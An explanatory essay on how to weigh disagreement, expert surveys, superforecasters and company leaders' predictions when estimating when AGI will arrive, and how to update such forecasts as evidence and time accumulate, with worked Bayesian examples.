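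Preparing for danger requires planning for an even earlier date. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue points out in *ai timelines* that people working on AI safety shouldn't treat the median as their deadline, because a solution that is ready only by then has a 50% chance of coming too late. To cut that chance to 10%, A would need a solution in about a year and a half, and C, whose median is 40 years, would need one in under nine years.

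Ord agrees that governments and universities should prepare more for the early arrival of AGI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. One reader replied that most of these people should still concentrate on early arrival. It is easier to plan for because the world will have changed less, and the reader thinks it would also be more dangerous. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival is less likely to help if AGI comes early.

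This reply doesn't require a short median. C gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in the first ten years and a 45% chance of arriving in the forty after that. Suppose an hour's work does four times as much good if AGI comes in the first decade, and C divides effort in proportion to probability times benefit. The weights are 0.48 for the early period and 0.45 for the later one, so C should spend slightly more than half the effort on the next ten years. If the early benefit is only twice as great, that share falls to about 35%. Halving the multiplier in this way changes C's plans more than moving the median from 40 years to 30 would. If C and a colleague disagree about what to work on, they may therefore do better to argue about the multiplier than about the date of AGI.

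## How much weight to give experts, forecasters and company leaders

Suppose you give AGI by 2076 a probability of 40%, and a friend who has read as much as you and reasons as carefully gives it 90%. The simple average is 65%, and averaging the log odds gives about 71%. Both methods assume that the two of you should settle on a probability between your estimates, which philosophers dispute.

### Meeting halfway

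The philosopher David Christensen gave the best-known example in 2007. Five friends split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and a friend who is about as good at arithmetic as you gets $45. Most people think you should now be no more confident in $43 than in $45. If she had said $450, more than the whole bill, you could safely conclude that she had made the mistake.

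Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a general version of this, the equal-weight view, which says that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree. Elga argues that if you gave your own conclusion more weight, you would decide in every disagreement that your peer had probably made the mistake. After enough disagreements, you would conclude that you were the better judge, without ever having checked who was right.

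Elga also raises two objections to his own view. Thoughtful people disagree about almost every difficult question, so the equal-weight view seems to leave us with no convictions. And if you have 99 peers, your own careful study counts for only a hundredth of the result, so you might as well take a poll. He answers that people who disagree about a complicated question usually disagree about many connected questions too. Someone who expects AGI soon and someone who doesn't will often also disagree about what test scores measure and how quickly companies adopt new technology. Neither expects the other to be right half the time, so they aren't peers in his sense and don't have to give each other's views equal weight. This reply lets us keep our convictions, but it also gives us an excuse to ignore people who disagree with us.

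In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal-weight view. He accepts that if your thermometer reads 68 degrees and a friend's equally reliable one reads 72, you have no reason to prefer your own. But a person's opinion is a response to evidence, and that response can be right or wrong. Suppose the evidence about AGI supports 40%, which is your estimate, and your friend reached 90% by mistake. Under the equal-weight view, you should both adopt 65%, so you have to abandon a correct answer because of her error. Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what each of you concluded from it. Your friend's 90% is a sign that you may have missed something, so you may have to move toward it, but not necessarily halfway. Philosophers use the term "steadfast" for views that sometimes let you keep your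 opinion in such a disagreement.

Kelly also questions whether the evidence always supports exactly one probability. If anything from 35% to 45% is reasonable, a person at 40% who meets someone at 44% has no obvious reason to change. Some of the disagreement about AGI is probably like this. For example, priors of *b* = 99 and *b* = 299 give 23% and 12% for the next fifty years, and neither is clearly unreasonable. But the odds for those two figures differ by a factor of only about 2, compared with 13.5 for 40% and 90%.

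*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) examines an awkward consequence of the equal-weight view. Many philosophers reject the view, so anyone who accepts it and regards them as peers has to become less confident in it. Kelly's view is hard to apply in practice, because you and your friend may both think you weighed the evidence correctly. Unless you can point to a mistake she would recognize, or to something you know and she doesn't, moving about halfway is a sensible default. If you think she is twice as reliable as you are, giving her twice the weight produces 73% with a simple average and 79% with log odds.

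### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must assign the same probability to a claim if they start from the same prior, update on their evidence by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other's.

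Two people who pool their evidence need not end up between their original estimates. Suppose you and your friend both started at 23%, then found entirely separate evidence that took you to 40% and her to 90%. Your evidence must have had a Bayes factor of about 2.3, and hers about 30. Multiplying these gives nearly 70, which takes 23% to about 95%, higher than either of your estimates before you talked. But if you had both started at 60%, your evidence would have counted against AGI, and pooling it with hers would give 80%.

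People who argue about AGI rarely meet these conditions. They start from different priors, make mistakes, and share most of their evidence. If you and your friend have read the same papers, multiplying your Bayes factors counts those papers twice. Aumann's theorem can still help explain why a disagreement has lasted. If two careful people have talked for hours and still differ, they started from different priors, one of them knows something the other hasn't learned, or at least one has reasoned badly.

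### Opinions based on the same evidence

Elga notes that a rule for many peers would have to allow for how independently they reached their conclusions. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. With a correlation of 0.2, ten are worth 3.6 and a thousand are worth just under five. So a large survey mostly removes the errors that individuals make on their own, and leaves the ones they share.

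In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier within days of each other. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) says METR's assessment of Anthropic was the most influential new evidence behind the alarm, and describes the people concerned as a small world. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised its forecasts because of that assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) welcomes most of these revisions, but argues that some people are overreacting and that many should have revised their forecasts months before.

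Suppose you think METR's assessment has a Bayes factor of 2 for some claim you consider 40% likely. Reading it should raise your probability to 57%. If you then hear that four well-known forecasters have moved because of the same assessment, and count each of them as another factor of 2, you reach 96% by counting mostly the same evidence repeatedly. Their reactions add a little, since any of them might have spotted a flaw. But they couldn't check the evidence that Anthropic withheld, so their agreement is only weak evidence that it was sound.

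Forecasters may also copy one another. Being wrong alone damages a forecaster's credibility more than being wrong with everyone else, so someone who privately expects AGI in 2060 might publish 2045 if their colleagues all say 2035. Published forecasts would then agree more closely than private opinions do.

### Who counts as a peer?

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord instead argues that everyone should have a broad distribution over the date of transformative AI because well-informed experts have disagreed about it for so long. A narrow distribution leaves very little chance that some of your peers see the matter more clearly than you do, although that happens about half the time. These experts also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge. Ord points out that many of them have broad distributions themselves, including people like Kokotajlo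 who are known for early dates.

Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to take a simple average of the three distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil drew in 2023. Erdil's published figures imply about 55% within fifty years, and Cotra's imply at least 85%. Kokotajlo now gives more than 90%, and if we use 92% for him, the average is about 77%. This figure is rough because it combines forecasts from different years and Erdil has since moved to earlier dates.

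We have to decide whose distributions to include before mixing them. Leaving out Erdil raises the average to about 89%. If we keep all three and add someone like Jobst Landgrebe, who thinks AGI is impossible, the average falls to 58%. The choice of experts matters far more here than whether we average probabilities or log odds.

Ord's argument is also stronger against exact dates than against the 50-year claim. He contrasts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in early 2025 that extremely capable AI would almost certainly exist by 2030, with Erdil, whose median for the automation of remote work is now 2045. Their disagreement is a good reason not to be sure of 2030, but it gives us little reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2076. That doubt has to come from people whose medians are much later than Erdil's.

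Unless an answer is absurd, we shouldn't exclude people just because their answer is different, which is the mistake Elga warned about. Elga would trust his weather forecaster about snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would decide she had gone mad. A prior of 12% or 41% is far too high for "AGI by 2076" to be that kind of prediction, though some people hear it that way. For answers that aren't absurd, we have to rate people on other grounds, such as their knowledge of the subject, past accuracy, and what they stand to gain. Elga calls this a huge and difficult question that depends on the subject, and he doesn't try to answer it.

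### AI researchers

AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, since they know how the systems work. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them four times, asking when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which researchers as a group gave each milestone a 50% chance.

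| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The "every task" dates and the 2098 figure come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) give the other "every occupation" dates.

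The dates in the two columns should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that outperformed people at every task could also do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, they were 69 years apart, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls surprising. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone gave inconsistent answers. Before answering, those asked about occupations had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have brought to mind obstacles that the word "task" doesn't.

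Survey support for the 50-year claim depends heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave more than a 50% chance by 2076 when the question said "every task". When it said "every occupation", they gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2076. Anyone who says "AI researchers think so" can therefore choose the wording that suits them. The large difference also suggests that many researchers don't have a settled opinion about the date.

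For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. These biases may work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026.

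Survey results also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent provides only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 10% for AGI by 2076, the combined forecast is 62% if the analysts use the mean and 80% if they use the median.

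In a 2025 survey of 475 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is only about current approaches, though people often quote it against AGI in general. It supports a low *p* in the earlier formula but gives no estimate of *q*. If *p* is 20%, *q* has to be 87.5% for the total to reach 90%. Someone who accepts the majority's view and still calls AGI "highly likely" must therefore be very confident that researchers will find another method.

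Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. In it, 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI by comparison with a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is an easier standard to meet than LEAP's.

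Karnofsky argues that nobody has the right job or training to be an expert on when AGI will arrive. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and forecasting is a different skill from building things. He compares relying only on AI developers to asking solar energy companies to forecast climate change, because they have only part of the relevant knowledge. He concedes that the people who study the question form a small and insular group. He thinks this is a reason to search hard for flaws in their arguments, but not to wait for a consensus that may come too late to be useful.

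### Superforecasters

If forecasting is a separate skill, superforecasters may do better than people who build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the design. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about disasters and technology. They worked alone at first, then in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

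The two groups hardly converged on the question that divided them most. After the discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eightfold difference in odds. Aumann's conditions for agreement weren't met, but these people had money at stake and months to talk, so it seems unlikely that more discussion would have led them to agree.

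The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives 49% by 2076. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047. The question and the forecasters differed, but the forecast chance of AGI by mid-century had roughly doubled in less than four years.

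The tournament's superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would advance. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run was $35 million by 2024 and $100 million by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already cost more than $100 million to train, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The superforecasters also gave an average probability of 2.3% to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were wrong too, but their probability was almost four times as high, which put them 1.9 bits ahead on the logarithmic score.

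Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions with deadlines of months or a few years. On such questions, expecting little change is usually right. This habit leads to bad forecasts when a quantity doubles several times before the deadline. But it may be less harmful for a 50-year claim, where forecasters have to weigh wars, stagnation and other interruptions that AI researchers may neglect.

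### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies know how well unreleased models perform, which outsiders can't learn from published results. But they benefit when investors expect a great deal. Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job.

The weight a leader's statement deserves depends on how likely they would be to make it if the evidence were poor. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of saying "AGI is close" if it is and a 60% chance if it isn't. The statement then has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and raises a listener's probability from 40% to only 50%. If the 60% were 10%, the factor would be 9 and the listener's probability would rise to 86%. We can't measure these chances, but precise predictions with deadlines deserve more attention than talk of a bright future, because a failed prediction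 hurts the leader who made it.

Anthropic made a fairly precise prediction. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a testable claim that, by the deadline, AI should be able to do virtually all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar work. If AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong.

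In the autumn of 2025, Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance. Its main reason was METR's trend, which implied that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. AI reached both levels in the first half of 2026, so the trend was at least six months too slow. But AI was still far from doing all of a company's research, and passing METR's tests is easier than doing the work itself.

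Redwood Research assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. If powerful AI arrives on time, the evidence will favour Anthropic's forecast over Redwood Research's by a factor of about 8. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Redwood Research's forecast by a factor of less than 2, because someone who says 50% expects to be wrong half the time. A missed forecast in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are poor forecasters, although a series of misses would be stronger evidence.

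It would also be very weak evidence about 2076. Redwood Research thinks AI this powerful is more likely than not within ten years, so the two sides disagree about the next few years, not about whether it will come. Inside knowledge is most useful over the same short period. Anthropic's staff may know what next year's model can do, but they know no more than anyone else about a model from 2050 or whether a war will interrupt research in the 2040s.

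### Scores so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares how well these groups predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that things company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

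Part of his evidence comes from LEAP, which surveys its panel every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table shows five measures that panelists forecast. For the two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), it shows Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
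| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

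All five forecasts were too low. AI researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although confirming the proof could take years.

Todd chose these comparisons himself, and he had something to gain from the result because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does, however, judge his own early forecasts to have been too slow. Forecasters didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also nearly right on a test of AI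 research and fairly close on two other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent people's forecasts much more harshly. By September 2026, only one of the five forecasts it had settled had come true, the one about a gold medal in mathematics. The failures included Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five forecasts are a very small sample, the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and language models check its verdicts. Much of the difference from Todd's assessment is that the site counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a failure, while Todd counts it as nearly right.

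Earlier forecasters made mistakes in both directions. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Similarly, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that the people who predicted rapid improvement have been right, but sees little sign so far of the transformed world that many of them predicted. Naam goes further and argues that benchmarks have exaggerated the improvement itself. But Todd and most of the forecasters he discusses correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

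People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on what AI would achieve by 2027. On a question about programming contests, the intervals differed so much that at most half could contain the right answer, even though respondents were free to answer "between 0% and 100%". People this overconfident about a two- or three-year question may well be overconfident about a 50-year one, whichever date they favour.

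### Eighteen months and fifty years

Most of the group forecasts are too low to support "highly likely". The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 66% chance of AGI by 2076, the 2022 superforecasters' answers about 49%, and the researchers' 2023 answers on occupations about 30%. Someone defending 90% could reply that these groups keep underestimating AI, so we should adjust their figures upward. Their record partly supports this, but less than it seems to.

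One reason is that the five surprises in Todd's table are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who wrongly expected the slower trend would have been too low on all five measures. If the correlation between the errors is 0.6, the five surprises provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent tests.

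Accuracy about the near future may also be weak evidence of good judgement about the distant future. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament's short-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. More accurate participants did not have systematically different views on long-term risk from less accurate ones.

Suppose the chance of AGI by 2076 is 95% on one view of AI and 55% on another, and you trust the two views equally. Your estimate is then 75%. If the events of the last 18 months were four times as probable on the first view as on the second, your trust should shift to 80% and 20%, and your estimate should rise to 87%. But this assumes that people who hold the second view give 55% because they expect slow progress. They might instead expect rapid progress until today's methods run out, followed by decades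 of searching for a missing idea. In that case, they would have predicted the last 18 months just as well, and you would have no reason to change your estimate from 75%.

Why a forecaster was wrong therefore matters more than the size of the error. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress affected every later year of her 2020 forecast, so correcting it moved the whole distribution. A superforecaster who misjudged how much companies would spend on data centres in 2026 was wrong about only two or three years, and has much less reason to change a forecast for the 2060s.

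## How to change the estimate as evidence arrives and years pass

A forecaster who expected slower AI progress by 2026 than actually occurred may have learned a lot about 2076 or almost nothing. Writing down what they expect before the evidence arrives can help forecasters avoid deciding afterward that the result was obvious all along, or that it proves what they already believed.

### Predictions before results

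Forecasters should write down the probability of each result they hope to learn from, first assuming the claim is true and then assuming it is false. When the result comes in, those two probabilities give the Bayes factor by which to multiply their odds.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author would radically shorten their timeline if Anthropic valued AI's help as much as having staff who worked without AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considered it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

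Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2036 and an 85% chance by 2076, and will find out next year whether AI has become this useful. They think there is a 30% chance that it will have if AGI arrives by 2036, and a 5% chance if AGI arrives later or never.

| | Before | If AI is that useful | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| AGI by 2076 | 85% | 95% | 83% |

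For the 10-year claim, the Bayes factor is 6, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 1. For the 50-year claim, it is only about 3.4, because more than half of the 85% probability comes from cases where AGI arrives after 2036, and the reader thinks the result is no more likely in those cases than if AGI never arrives.

Suppose next year's best model beats this year's on a programming test. The reader would have given this a 97% chance whether or not AGI is coming by 2076, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the estimate stays at 85%, however impressive the score. Someone at 10% who gave the same two probabilities should stay at 10%. A surprising result also leaves the estimate unchanged if it was equally unlikely either way. It may show that the forecaster understands AI badly, but it doesn't show whether their estimate is too high or too low.

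In the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, a 2022 post by Matthew Barnett, a sceptic went through another commenter's published year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. The sceptic roughly agreed with most of the predictions but expected smaller economic effects, so much of the story could come true without changing either person's view. They disagreed about whether AI would be able to order a USB stick online by 2024, so the result of that modest test would be more informative to them than all the predictions they shared.

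Forecasters also need to decide in advance how to measure the result. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier. A forecaster who had written only "four times as productive" could claim that the result was three times the threshold. But these were informal polls, and Redwood Research's condition concerns the whole company's work.

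### Changes you can see coming

The reader in the table thinks there is a 15% chance that AI is that useful. On average, they expect their probability of AGI by 2036 to be (0.15 × 80%) + (0.85 × 33%), or 40%, which is their current estimate. The same is true of any forecaster who follows the rules of probability, so someone who expects to be at 50% next year, on average, should be at 50% now.

The reader can still think a small change in one direction is likely, as long as an unlikely change in the other direction is large enough to balance it. The reader is 85% sure that next year's news will lower their estimate. But nobody at 40% can be 90% sure of reaching 45%, because even if their estimate fell to zero in the remaining cases, the average would be 40.5%, which is above 40%. Similarly, someone at 45% can put the chance of their estimate ever reaching 90% at no more than 50%.

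In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith discussed people who break this rule. They accept in the abstract that AI will become very capable, and they can tell that seeing such a system up close will make them much more worried, but they don't become more worried now. Carlsmith was writing mainly about the risk of catastrophe, but the same thing happens with estimates of when AGI will arrive. Someone may put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20% while knowing that next year's better model, which they fully expect, will make it feel like 40%. The rule implies that either 20% is too low today or they should distrust the feeling when it comes, but it doesn't settle which.

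In November 2026, thezvi made a similar complaint about people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR reported on Anthropic. He asked what they had expected a report from inside the company to say. He points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up its progress at least 1.5-fold. Infobae adds that the technical document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7-fold, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Someone who already believed Anthropic's numbers would have learned little from METR's report, and thezvi made only minor changes to his forecasts.

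A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to exaggerate, so an outside check of its claim can justify a larger change in the estimate than the claim itself. But anyone who thought the check would probably confirm the claim should have made part of that change before seeing the result.

### How much movement is too much?

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test of whether people change their minds too much or too little. The test adds up the squares of the changes in a person's probability *p*. On average, the total should equal the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which measures uncertainty and is largest at 50%.

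The test follows from the rule about averages. Suppose today's probability is *p* and tomorrow's is *q*, which must equal *p* on average. Then the average of (*q* − *p*)² equals the average of *q*² minus *p*², and so does the average fall in uncertainty from *p*(1 − *p*) to *q*(1 − *q*).

For someone at 90%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, so their squared changes between now and the day we learn whether AGI arrived by 2076 should add up to about 0.09 on average. A single change of 30 points reaches that total, as do nine changes of ten points. Someone whose 50-year probability jumps by ten points every few months would reach it within about three years.

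But one person's record can't show that they reason badly. Imagine a forecaster at 50% who sees two independent studies of whether AGI will arrive by 2076, each with an 80% chance of being right. The first study's answer is yes, which raises the forecaster's estimate to 80%. The second's is no, which returns it to 50%. Each change squared is 0.09, for a total of 0.18, while uncertainty hasn't fallen at all, so the forecaster looks far too jumpy despite having updated correctly both times.

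Two such studies disagree 32% of the time, so even a perfect forecaster will look erratic in about a third of such cases. In the other 68%, the studies agree, the forecaster ends at 94% or 6%, the squared changes total 0.11, and uncertainty falls by 0.195. Over both cases, movement averages (0.32 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.11), or about 0.13, and the fall in uncertainty averages 0.68 × 0.195, also about 0.13.

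The test needs many questions with largely separate evidence. A hundred people's forecasts of the date of AGI don't meet this requirement, because the forecasters all respond to the same news.

### What waiting does to a median

Time passing without AGI is evidence, and it moves a forecaster's median later even if they learn nothing else. Forecaster A, described earlier, has a lognormal distribution with a median wait of 6 years and a σ of 1.1, which gives AGI a 5.2% chance of arriving in the first year. If it doesn't arrive, A removes that 5.2% and scales up the remaining probability to total 100%. The new median is the point where the original cumulative curve reached 52.6%, which is 6.44 years from the original start, so A's median date moves about five months later.

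For forecaster C, whose median is 40 years, the same uneventful year moves the median date only about three weeks later. Each forecaster's 50-year probability falls by less than a fifth of a percentage point. After ten uneventful years, A's median would still be about eight years away, further off than at the start. A forecaster can follow the rules exactly and still have a date for AGI that keeps receding, though people often mock forecasters for this.

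Metaculus's pooled forecasts show what can happen in practice.

| Median for | August 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | April 2027 | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| "General" AI | July 2032 | June 2033 | October 2032 |

The "weakly general" median moved 16 months later in 11 months, much more than A's five months in a year. Much of the difference could come simply from time passing without the event. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away, so the next 11 months were a large part of the expected wait. If the event hasn't happened after those 11 months, a lognormal forecast with that median moves about ten months later if σ is 1.1 and nearly 17 if σ is 1.4.

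But waiting doesn't explain the timing. Six months of the 16-month slip came between August and October 2025, when waiting alone would have moved those curves by two months at most. Some forecasters may have reread the criteria. Somebody also has to run the tests, and a company with a capable system has little reason to do so. The group of people forecasting may have changed too.

General opinion may also have shifted toward later dates. In January 2026, Antena 3's Romanian report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quoted the AI risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had moved their dates later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

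But the harder question's median moved only three months later overall. Judging by its published quartiles, the passage of time alone would have moved it roughly six to fifteen months later, so the forecasters must have become somewhat more optimistic about the harder system. Any extra delay on the easier question therefore probably had more to do with its particular tests than with AI in general.

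To separate the effect of time passing from the effect of new evidence, a forecaster can take last year's curve, remove the part that has passed, scale the rest up to 100%, and compare the result with this year's curve. The forecaster should be able to explain any remaining difference.

### Two revisions from 2022

In 2022, two years after her report on biological anchors, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and gave detailed reasons. She calculated that this multiplied her odds by about 3.

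Most of her reasons came from further thought rather than new events. She now believed that AI only had to automate AI research to transform the world, because it could then help build systems to do everything else. She had also found that her 2020 figure for the computation a dollar could buy was nearly ten times too low. AI had kept improving since 2020 as developers used more computation, but this raised her confidence only modestly because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up existing techniques would work. Progress on some tests had also beaten forecasters' expectations.

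She worried that she might still be revising her dates too slowly, since a large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement. But she also saw pressure to make a large one, because for two years the people around her had often told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

Cotra's revision affected near dates most. The year by which she gave transformative AI a 60% chance moved from about 2064 to about 2050. After that, she expected her probability to climb only slowly to 75% if the models behind her early dates were mostly wrong. Neither forecast made transformative AI "highly likely" within 50 years. In November 2026, she concluded that AI was already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, the effect she had given more weight in 2022.

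Barnett was known for forecasting late dates, and earlier in 2022 he had offered to bet against people with short timelines. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he moved his median to 2047, with 2035 as the most likely year, for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30% or something equally significant happens. Using ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could reason through long arguments better than he'd thought. He attributed the change to his own earlier ignorance rather than to any great advance in the new model. Another commenter, whose median was already between 2032 and 2042, had seen much the same things in ChatGPT and did not change it.

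Barnett had also built a forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037. He didn't trust it much, but he trusted it more than his intuition. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, down from 20. Almost everyone else had also moved to earlier dates, and he counted that as evidence even after allowing for people following one another.

Barnett's forecast included a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong about all of this. His revised view therefore also falls short of 90%, unless transformative AI would arrive within 50 years in many of those cases too.

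### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its estimates more publicly than anyone else. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent.

| Date | Forecast | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AI to automate coding | |
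| December 2025 | Automated coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

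The change in the last row is even bigger than it looks, because replacing researchers is harder than automating coding. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

When the group pushed back its dates, Kokotajlo said its forecasts had already been later than 2027 when it published the scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that he now expected "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

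People who graded the scenario got different results depending on what they counted. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September 2025, which put progress about a month behind. These were the easiest predictions to check. The group's own grading later put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but the help that AI gave to researchers was at only 17%. The last figure mattered most because the scenario depended on AI speeding up its own development. By November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario.

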